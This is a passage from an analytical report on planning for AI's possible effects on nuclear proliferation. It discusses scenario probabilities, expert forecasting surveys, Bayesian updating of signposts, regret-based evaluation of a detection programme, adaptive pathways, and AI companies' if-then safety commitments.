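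The change of opinion suggests that experts favour whatever works in the scenario they are given, which is another reason to include a future like the plateau in the set. Their preference for flexibility is more encouraging, because a flexible plan is easier to correct when the future turns out differently. But it does not prove that they chose well, since some of these investments would last for decades and flexibility usually means giving something up.

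Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported more favourable results in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). In their experiment, scenario planning improved management students' decisions and made the students less likely to change their choice when the same problem was worded differently. But in a 2019 experiment by Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal, people forecast demand for products and decided how much to produce, and giving them an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could make both the forecasts and the production decisions worse.

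The tasks were very different, which may explain much of the disagreement. Past sales help predict next month's demand, and a vivid story can distract people from them. A government considering AI and nuclear weapons has no comparable data, so scenarios may do less harm there and more good. No published experiment appears to have tested this with officials who work on nuclear proliferation. Researchers could start by giving some of these officials a full set of scenarios and others a single forecast, then comparing how well the two groups' plans cope with a future neither has seen.

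## Should scenarios carry probabilities, and how should new evidence change them?

A government choosing between a detection programme and other uses of its money will want to know how likely each scenario is, but the official AI scenarios do not include estimates of likelihood. GO-Science puts them outside the scope of its 2026 edition, and Hobbs and colleagues assign none to the OECD's four scenarios because they consider the course of AI too uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, instead asks panels of experts for numerical estimates.

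GO-Science argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty and that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence too weak to discount any of their four scenarios. But analysts who decline to give probabilities must still choose which futures to include. GO-Science lists continued growth in AI capabilities among its key findings and has no scenario in which growth stops, while the OECD considers a plateau plausible. Leaving out a plateau amounts to judging it too unlikely or too unimportant to plan for, and readers cannot tell which.

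### The same argument about the climate

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, called them all equally sound and gave none a probability. A year later it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8 °C was likely or remote. If the experts did not estimate this, he argued, people who knew less would make their own guesses. Treating all the scenarios as equally likely would not help either, because the estimated chance of dangerous warming would then depend on which scenarios and climate models the analyst happened to combine.

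Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate many physical quantities from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made. They feared that probabilities would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

Their objection is strongest when the reader of the scenarios also makes the choices. It is weaker for a planner who has to prepare for other people's choices, as in nuclear proliferation, where foreign leaders and AI companies make the decisions that matter most.

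The later history mostly supports Schneider's warning. In 2011 climate researchers published four new pathways, the highest of which was RCP8.5. Its developers meant it as a high-end case in a world without climate policy, but many studies and news reports called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Nature* in 2020, pointing out that the pathway needed coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year. They found that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and argued that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century.

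The IPCC's 2021 report still gave its scenarios no probabilities, but it described the likelihood of such high emissions as low because of recent changes in the energy sector. The researchers who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling have since dropped that high-emissions pathway as implausible and chosen a lower one as their high case.

A probability assigned in 2011 would have needed revising too, since coal use had been growing fast and few people expected solar power to become so cheap. But a probability would have made it harder to present an extreme case as the expected one. Allison and Herzog's worst case, in which AI rivals a weapon design team within a few years, could easily be mistaken for the expected case too.

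### Asking experts for numbers

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people how likely AI in 2030 was to match each of three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, but it did not have to be in use.

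According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the panel included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Members of the public also took part. The average economist gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the combined probability of moderate or rapid progress was 61% among economists, 62% among AI specialists, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public.

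This agreement between groups is useful to a planner, but the numbers look more exact than they are. An earlier FRI survey shows how much their meaning depends on the wording of the question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave similar scenarios to a panel that FRI surveys repeatedly. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but the question had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

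*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) uses a volcano to show that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks the volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 should answer "100%" if asked what share of volcanologists will then say that it has erupted, because nearly all of them will know whether it did.

Even asking an expert for the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" would not give the expert's own probability of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and to choose it by mistake 20% of the time if progress is slower. The expert should therefore give a 36% chance that the panel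 chooses "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

FRI corrected its report, but it had a good reason to ask experts how the panel would vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas FRI can count the panel's votes and score each forecast against them. titotal suggests asking experts both what they believe and how they expect the panel to vote, with the second answer used for scoring.

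The choice of scenarios can also influence the answers. The survey's slowest scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thinks AI has less than a 0.1% chance of achieving everything in that scenario by the end of 2030. Connacher Murphy of FRI replied that some panellists thought AI had already achieved it. FRI told people to choose the closest match, so anyone who expected a plateau could pick "slow", but the result would not show how many did. The survey is therefore a poor source for a nuclear planner, who needs to know how likely a detection programme is to be wasted.

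Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events.

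Better procedures can remove some of the confusion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone and then discuss them as a group. They practise on simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning. But no procedure can supply the missing past cases, so planners should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. In LEAP, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

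### What experts said about biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks conditional questions, which are closer to what Grübler and Nakicenovic thought scenarios were for. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A planner can use these estimates without accepting the panel's view of how fast AI will progress.

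No comparable survey appears to exist for nuclear proliferation. The nearest is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

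The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought that these measures could remove most of the added risk.

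If an expert gave AI a 10% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026, the risk without that success would have to be (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5) / 0.9, or about 0.17%, for the first two figures to be consistent. The chance of success could not be above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Medians from different questions need not fit together exactly, but the figures make sense only if most experts thought early success was unlikely.

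Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists, but only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By their own figures, the experts should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that experts do not necessarily make such changes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a very similar question some months after o3's result, and the median estimate was again 0.3%.

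This does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the later panel was different. The experts in the first study may also have assumed that an AI able to match the virologists so soon would be far more capable in other ways than o3 turned out to be. Either way, it would be better for a planner to ask the experts again than to raise a risk estimate fivefold just because AI has passed the test named in an old survey.

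### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because everything in the shorter version still has to happen. Yet details often make a story more convincing by supplying causes. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break could also have happened without an invasion.

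The "open design team" scenario requires four things by 2035. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of reaching the design-team level. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance of wide access, then a 60% chance of easier production, then a 60% chance that detection lags. The scenario then has about a 5% chance (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). The story in which two states announce their weapons before anyone discovers them is easy to picture, but it is even less likely.

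Considering more scenarios does not necessarily correct this. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later co-founded FRI, describes experiments in which experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. When Tetlock broke the broad outcomes into more specific stories, the experts found something plausible in many of them, and the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 1. Open-minded experts, who usually made better forecasts, inflated their estimates the most, apparently because they could imagine more ways for each story to come true.

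A planner can make the probabilities add up to 1 by dividing each by their total, but the scenarios with the best stories will still get too large a share. It is better to estimate probabilities for a few broad categories first and then divide each one up. For AI, the categories could be whether the best system in 2035 is an adviser, a specialist or a design team. Every possible future belongs to one of these if "adviser" also covers anything weaker. The five nuclear scenarios cover only five of the 20 consistent combinations, so they do not work as categories, and their probabilities should add up to less than 1.

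### Choosing signposts

Planners need to revise these estimates regularly. A signpost is an observation they choose in advance because it is more likely in one scenario than in another. They can measure its value by dividing its probability in one scenario by its probability in the other. If the result is 1, the observation cannot help them tell the scenarios apart, even if it gets wide news coverage.

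The table ranks four possible signposts for the nuclear scenarios. The numbers are invented probabilities of seeing each signpost by the end of 2030, and the last column divides the highest probability by the lowest.

| Signpost | Plateau | Locked gates | Helpful factory | Guarded design team | Open design team | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably completes month-long engineering projects outside software | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
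| Inspectors use new AI-assisted detection tools in most countries they visit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Novices with AI do at least twice as well as others in a large laboratory trial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| AI completes most three-month software projects unaided | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.4 |

Reliable work outside software is the best sign of AI's level, because an AI at the adviser level would rarely manage it. The adoption of detection tools reveals almost nothing about AI's level, but it is the only one of the four signs that distinguishes the plateau scenario from the locked gates scenario. Adoption also changes slowly and partly in public, which gives planners time to react.

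Uplift trials with novices rank lower because AI is at least a good adviser in every scenario, and a good adviser can help beginners. A trial in which trained engineers run a harmless industrial process would be more useful because it could show whether AI makes production easier.

Software projects come last because AI has improved so much at software that even the plateau scenario allows for long projects. This measure also changes fastest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began in April. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. A planner who watched only this number might conclude that the open design team scenario was close, but the number would rise quickly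 in the other scenarios too.

Better measures of AI progress would also leave much of the dispute unsettled. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-term economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. The argument about design and production suggests that the same is true of nuclear weapons. Planners therefore need signposts for production, detection and AI access. For access, they could track how many months the best freely downloadable models lag behind the best models of any kind, which would help distinguish the guarded design team scenario from the open one.

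Each signpost needs an exact definition. FRI asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A planner who had not settled such cases in advance could count the event or ignore it, depending on which scenario they found more convincing at the time.

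Planners can also check whether a signpost would be informative before paying to measure it. In a pilot study with FRI, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how they would change their forecasts after hypothetical test results. If no result would change anyone's forecast, the test is probably not worth running as a signpost.

### Working through an update

Suppose a planner gives the best AI in 2035 a 0.3 chance of being an adviser, 0.5 of being a specialist and 0.2 of being a design team. Then, in 2028, AI passes the first signpost in the table by completing month-long engineering projects outside software. The planner had estimated the chance of this at 0.1 if the best AI in 2035 is an adviser, 0.4 if it is a specialist and 0.8 if it is a design team. The estimate for an adviser is above zero because the projects might turn out to be easier than ordinary engineering.

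Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation and then divides by the total.

| Level in 2035 | Before | Chance of the observation | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Specialist | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Design team | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.39 | 1.00 |

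The chance of a design team doubles, and the chance of an adviser falls by about three quarters. The chance of a specialist hardly changes, and it remains the most likely level. A planner who switched to whichever level best explained the news would now prepare only for a design team, even though that level is still less likely than not.

A planner who would raise the probability of a design team if AI passed the signpost should also lower it if AI fails to. If AI had not passed the signpost by the end of 2030, the probabilities would become about 0.44, 0.49 and 0.07.

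People who start with different probabilities can use the same signpost. A sceptic who starts with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 ends up with about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31. The two still disagree, but for both, the odds of a design team relative to an adviser have risen eightfold. This partly answers Grübler and Nakicenovic, because planners who cannot agree on a scenario's probability may still agree in advance on what would make it more likely.

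Parry and colleagues recorded how forecasters responded to the results of a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters expected 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

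A small change was reasonable, given the limits of the trial. The forecasters also said their median estimate would move the other way, to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their answers moved closer together after the trial, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the agreement may partly reflect a wish to fit in.

### Counting the same evidence twice

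Suppose a second test of engineering projects appears a month after the first, and AI passes that too. If the planner treats it as independent evidence, with the same chances of passing (0.1, 0.4 and 0.8), the probability of a design team rises from 0.41 to 0.61 and that of an adviser falls to about 0.01.

But two tests of the same AI are rarely independent. They may use similar tasks, and the developer may have trained the model for that kind of work. If so, an AI that has passed the first test will probably pass the second, whichever scenario comes true by 2035. Suppose the chances of passing the second test, given success in the first, are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in the three scenarios. The probability of a design team then rises only from 0.41 to 0.43. If the second test repeats the first, the probability should not rise at all.

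The planner should therefore ask how surprising the second result would be to someone who already knew the first. Scores on ten software benchmarks that rise together may deserve little more weight than one score. A factory trial, run by different people with different tasks, could justify a much larger change in the probabilities even if it produced only one number.

### What silence shows

No government or company has publicly confirmed that AI helped a nuclear weapons programme. How much this should reassure a planner depends on how likely such help would be to become public.

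Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that some secret programme is already getting important help from AI, and a year passes without any report of one. If such a programme had an 80% chance of becoming public within the year, the planner's estimate should fall to about 5%. If it had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall to about 19%. The second case is probably closer to reality, because secret programmes have often stayed hidden for years.

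A lack of published results can even be a bad sign if officials choose what to publish. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government's tests of AI on nuclear questions gave alarming results. If the government would publish reassuring results half the time but alarming ones only a tenth of the time, then seeing nothing published raises that chance to about 31%. If it routinely keeps all such tests secret, the chance stays at 20%. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's models, but the planner has to find out which rule applies before drawing any conclusion from the lack of published results.

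## How do planners use a set of scenarios?

Planners can use a set of scenarios without deciding how likely each one is. They can work out how a policy would fare in each future, look for the assumptions it depends on, and commit now only to the parts that cannot wait. GO-Science published its 2026 scenarios to help policymakers test their assumptions and develop policies that suit different AI futures.

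### Testing a plan in each scenario

In a stress test, the planner supposes that one scenario comes true, notes where a policy would fail in it, then repeats this for the others. Suppose a government wants AI companies to let only approved customers use their most capable models. Of the five scenarios for 2035, this rule would matter most in the guarded design team, where it would keep a very capable AI away from most governments. It would come too late in the open design team, where the models have already spread. It would achieve little in the plateau or the locked gates, where AI contributes little to any weapon. In the helpful factory, it would have to cover AI that thousands of ordinary manufacturers use. The rule is therefore most useful if AI becomes very capable while its developers still control it, and the government would have to act before they lose that control.

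The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends a more demanding test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Anyone who proposes a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every government and company in the story is doing what best serves its interests.

The group tried this on a plan of its own, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that the two countries would have trouble checking each other's compliance because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group then added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and the exercise changed what it considers urgent today.

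A nuclear detection programme has a similar gap. Suppose its new sensors find a suspicious building in 2032, but the government responsible refuses to admit inspectors. If other countries cannot agree on sanctions, that government can finish its weapon openly. Allison and Herzog's model omits this outcome because it counts only undetected attempts. A planner who wrote the story would see that the programme also needs an agreed response to what it finds.

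The AI Futures Project warns that writers may become too confident in a future they have described in detail, and that readers can't tell which details the argument depends on. It treats working in one scenario as a minimum test for a policy, because the policy may still fail in most others.

### Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

In assumption-based planning, planners start with a finished plan and look for what could make it fail. *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), by Dewar, Builder and colleagues, describes the method, which RAND developed for the US Army. Dewar's later book of the same name sets out five steps. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, then picks out those that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (events could overturn them). The planner then chooses signposts that would show such an assumption weakening, shaping actions that make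 it more likely to hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure.

Dewar's example is a dinner on a restaurant patio. Phoning ahead to reserve a place is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour beforehand about borrowing a car, in case your own breaks down, is a hedging action. The table shows the same steps applied to the detection programme.

| Load-bearing, vulnerable assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
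|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected countries allow the new instruments | How many countries approve them each year | Agree on rules for commercial secrets before the instruments are ready | Develop sensors that work from outside a site |
| Other governments act on what the programme finds | How long they take to respond to a reported violation | Agree on sanctions in advance | Prepare to protect threatened neighbours |
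| Funding lasts for ten years | Yearly budget votes | Share the cost among several countries | Build first the instruments that are useful by themselves |

Dewar considers the method most useful for finding assumptions that planners did not know they had made. In 1987 his team noticed that a proposed US military doctrine assumed the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the doctrine's writers then addressed the point explicitly. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth, but the market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar concedes that it is hard to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented.

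### Choosing whether to fund the detection programme

Allison and Herzog publish enough results to work through the decision on whether to fund their large, early detection programme. Their model has no costs, so suppose, for illustration, that the programme costs $20 billion and the government would pay $100 billion to avert one undetected attempt. The six futures combine the three AI paths with two assumptions about how states behave. Under the first, which the paper calls "opportunism", more states try for a weapon when detection falls far behind. Under the second, the rate of attempts stays the same.

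| Future | Undetected attempts averted in ten years | Net gain from funding, $ billion | Regret if the government funds it | Regret if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, states respond | 0.17 | −3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Disruptive AI, states respond | 0.23 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Transformative AI, states respond | 0.54 | 34.2 | 0 | 34.2 |
| Limited AI, no response | 0.17 | −3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Disruptive AI, no response | 0.13 | −7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
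| Transformative AI, no response | 0.015 | −18.5 | 18.5 | 0 |

If states respond, the programme averts the most attempts on the Transformative path, even though its percentage reduction is smallest there. It averts 38% of 1.44 attempts, or 0.54, compared with 98% of 0.17, or about 0.17, on the Limited path. If states don't respond, it averts the most attempts on the slowest path and almost none on the fastest.

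Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. The largest possible regret is $18.5 billion if a government funds the programme and $34.2 billion if it refuses, so a government that wants to keep its worst regret small should fund it. But funding is the better choice in only two of the six futures, so a government that chooses the option that is better in more futures would refuse. The count depends on which futures the planner listed, and the worst regret depends on a single extreme future, so neither rule is enough to decide on its own.

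Planners can work out what someone would have to believe to prefer each choice. On the Transformative path, funding the programme pays off on average if the chance that states respond is above about 35%. On the Limited path, the programme returns slightly less than it costs whether or not states respond. If the three AI paths are equally likely, funding breaks even when the chance of a response is about 46%. Two officials who put that chance at 60% and 90% can agree to fund the programme without settling their dispute. A colleague who puts it at 20% would disagree with both, even if all three expected the same progress in AI.

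A robust option does acceptably well in every scenario, so the planner has to decide what counts as acceptable before seeing the results. Suppose the government can accept a loss of up to $10 billion. The programme isn't robust if it costs $20 billion, but it is if it costs $10 billion, because it then gains in five scenarios and loses $8.5 billion in the sixth. It would have to cost less than about $1.5 billion to gain in all six.

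### Searching many futures for failures

A set of six futures may leave out the one that matters. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to test plans in hundreds or thousands of futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle. Decision-makers set out their goals, options and uncertainties, and a computer tests the options under many combinations of assumptions. Analysts look for what the failures have in common. The decision-makers can then weigh the trade-offs or change the plan and repeat the analysis.

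An early study used the method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers kept 1,611 varied sets of input values that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but predicted emissions for the middle of this century differed among them by up to a factor of ten. Agreement with the past was therefore a poor way to choose among them. Using the tax and subsidies together was robust whether the researchers judged it by its worst regret or by the range of futures in which it did well.

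A small version of this search for the detection programme also includes a higher rate of attempts, 0.12 a year, which would be the rate if only half of past programmes had been found. This multiplies every number of averted attempts in the table by 2.4. The $20 billion programme pays off in seven of the 12 futures. At the lower rate, it pays off only if states are responsive and AI is at least Disruptive. At the higher rate, it pays off unless AI is Transformative and states don't respond.

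The programme fails under that last combination at both rates, because detection falls behind almost at once and there are no extra attempts to deter. Such a search also helps planners see what to add to the plan, and the obvious addition here is a measure that makes states less likely to try at all.

If security guarantees to nervous governments removed all of the extra temptation, the expected number of undetected attempts on the Transformative path would fall from 1.44 to 0.40, nearly twice the reduction from the detection programme. Adding the programme would then lower the number by only another 0.015. The two measures partly replace each other, so planners can't add up their separate benefits. The total would be 1.58, more than the 1.44 attempts expected without either measure.

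No guarantee would work that well, so there is still a case for doing both. But the government should judge them together, and the programme is worth most if diplomacy fails.

### Starting now or waiting

Adaptive pathways come mainly from water management, where planners in countries such as the Netherlands have to build flood defences without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes plans that start with steps planners are unlikely to regret much and keep later options open. Every policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its goals. To find the last safe date for a decision, the planner estimates when the tipping point will arrive and subtracts the lead time, which is how long the next policy takes to study, prepare and put into effect.

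Suppose ordinary detection stops being good enough in 2036. If a new detection system takes five years to build and inspected countries then take two years to approve it, the government has to decide to build it by 2029. If ordinary detection stops being good enough in 2032 instead, the government should have decided in 2025. Negotiating the approvals now would move these dates to 2031 and 2027. The negotiations cost little compared with the instruments, and without them it would already be too late to have the system ready in the faster scenario.

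Allison and Herzog's equations can also be used to estimate roughly how waiting would affect the results. Suppose the government spends two years watching AI progress, then carries out the full programme, with every upgrade two years late. The last two columns show the undetected attempts averted if states respond. The late-start figures are calculated from the equations, with the strength of the states' response set to fit the published results.

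| AI path | Start on time | Start two years late |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Transformative | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Waiting loses almost none of the benefit if AI levels off, but about half of it if AI improves extremely fast. Allison and Herzog likewise conclude that when enabling technology grows steeply, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does. The model's decade began in 2025, so a government starting in 2027 would already be in the last column. By then it would have learned something about AI but probably little about how states respond, which matters at least as much to the decision.

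### Which measures suit which scenarios

The table sorts the main policy options by the scenarios in which they would help. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on powerful enough computers.

| Measure | Scenarios in which it helps | When it has to start |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting existing weapons-usable material | All five | Now |
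| More inspectors and better ordinary inspections | All five, but in the locked gates only in countries that still admit inspectors | Now, since training takes years |
| Security guarantees and other diplomacy that reduces demand for weapons | All five | Now, since trust takes years |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Mainly the guarded design team | Before a model is worth stealing for weapons work |
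| Limiting access to approved customers | Mainly the guarded design team | Before anyone releases the weights |
| Sensors that work from outside a site | Mainly the locked gates and open design team | Years before the government needs them |
| Rules that let inspectors adopt new tools quickly | All five, but most where detection lags | Years ahead, since countries have to agree |

The first three are worth having whatever happens to AI. Material security keeps states from skipping the slowest stage, and a capable AI would be most useful to a state that had skipped it. Diplomacy helps on every AI path because it reduces the number of attempts. Allison and Herzog suggest security guarantees tailored to particular countries and shared international services for nuclear fuel.

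Controls on AI models are harder to justify if AI continues only to give advice, because they would burden many users to withhold help that is available elsewhere. The controls quickly become more valuable as AI gets closer to doing the work of a design team. Allison and Herzog would also update the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and goods with military uses, to cover downloadable models that someone could adapt for weapons work.

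A measure may have to start early even if it is valuable only in the scenarios where AI helps most. Nobody can recall model weights that a company has published or a thief has copied, so controls introduced after a model proves dangerous will not cover those copies. Companies can strengthen their security first, because it also protects them from ordinary theft, and wait for stronger evidence before restricting customers.

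Detection needs the longest preparation. Allison and Herzog propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative to bring together governments, inspectors and technology companies. It would offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, build prototype sensors, and have teams look for new routes to a weapon so that others could prepare to detect them. They also want standing technical bodies to revise inspection methods as technology changes, and groups of volunteer countries to try out new tools. Much of this costs far less than a fleet of satellites and would shorten the time needed to deploy one.

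### Cost, lost research and enforcement

One objection is that money for exotic detectors would come out of the budget for ordinary inspections, which help in every scenario. Allison and Herzog call the cost of early investment modest compared with the losses it averts, but they estimate neither amount. In the worked example, cutting the cost from $20 billion to $10 billion changes the answer in three of the six futures, so a serious proposal needs a budget. The government could protect the inspection budget and fund the programme in stages. Staging limits the possible waste but loses some of the benefit of starting early.

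Restrictions on AI would also hold back harmless research, because a developer can't easily remove a general model's weapons-related abilities and keep the rest. They would hinder inspectors too, since commercial technology can improve warning and support arms control, according to Shaw and colleagues. Companies can partly address these problems by restricting particular uses and giving vetted researchers fuller access, but only while the model stays on computers they control. Governments could also let each restriction expire unless new evidence justifies renewing it, but some useful research would still suffer.

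The objection that states will get around the controls is the hardest to answer. A government that suppliers refuse to serve can download an older model, steal a newer one or turn to another country's companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and China is not a member, so an update to its controls would probably be slow and incomplete. Even so, temporary controls can help if they delay access long enough for detection to improve. They may most hinder states with few experts, which would struggle to adapt a stolen model by themselves. In every scenario, a planner should assume that these controls will work for only a limited time and ask what will replace them.

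### Triggers and the companies' if-then commitments

A trigger is a signpost value at which a planned action starts. AI companies have used triggers in their safety policies as if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. GovAI adds that such policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

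A trigger has to leave enough time for the action. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete projects that take an expert 160 hours, the length of the projects it can complete doubles every seven months, and new safeguards take 21 months to build. The length will double three times in those 21 months, so the company has to start building the safeguards when AI can complete 20-hour projects. The model may look harmless at that point, and many people will think it is too early to act.

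Some alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will become dangerous within the lead time, and an early test gives an alarm in 80% of the cases where it will and 20% of the cases where it won't. True and false alarms then each have a 16% chance of occurring, so half of all alarms are false. That rate is acceptable if an alarm starts a study or a prototype, but much less acceptable if it stops the release of a useful model.

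Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish weak signals, which give people time to study and prepare, from strong signals that a tipping point is likely. When the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and water supply, received signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it ordered more research and left the plan unchanged for now.

Haasnoot and colleagues also ask whether a signpost is measurable, timely and reliable, whether it will convince the people who have to act, and whether it is connected to an institution that can act. These qualities can conflict. Tests of AI ability give early warning because they measure the cause of the change. A trial inspection that failed to find a simulated secret facility would come later, but it would probably do more to convince a finance ministry. A detection programme could start preparing in response to the AI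 test results and release the larger sums if trial inspections failed.

Somebody also has to decide whether the trigger condition is met. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* treats this partly as a question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. Under their own policies, AI companies usually run and interpret the tests themselves, and they can rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. A nuclear plan should specify whether a forecast can meet the trigger condition, and someone other than the organisation that pays for the action should decide whether the condition is met.

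An organization can also drop the action itself. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He says Anthropic dropped that commitment because it did not think that blindly keeping it while competitors went ahead would make the world safer. Anthropic (2026) explained that more than two years of experience had taught it the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

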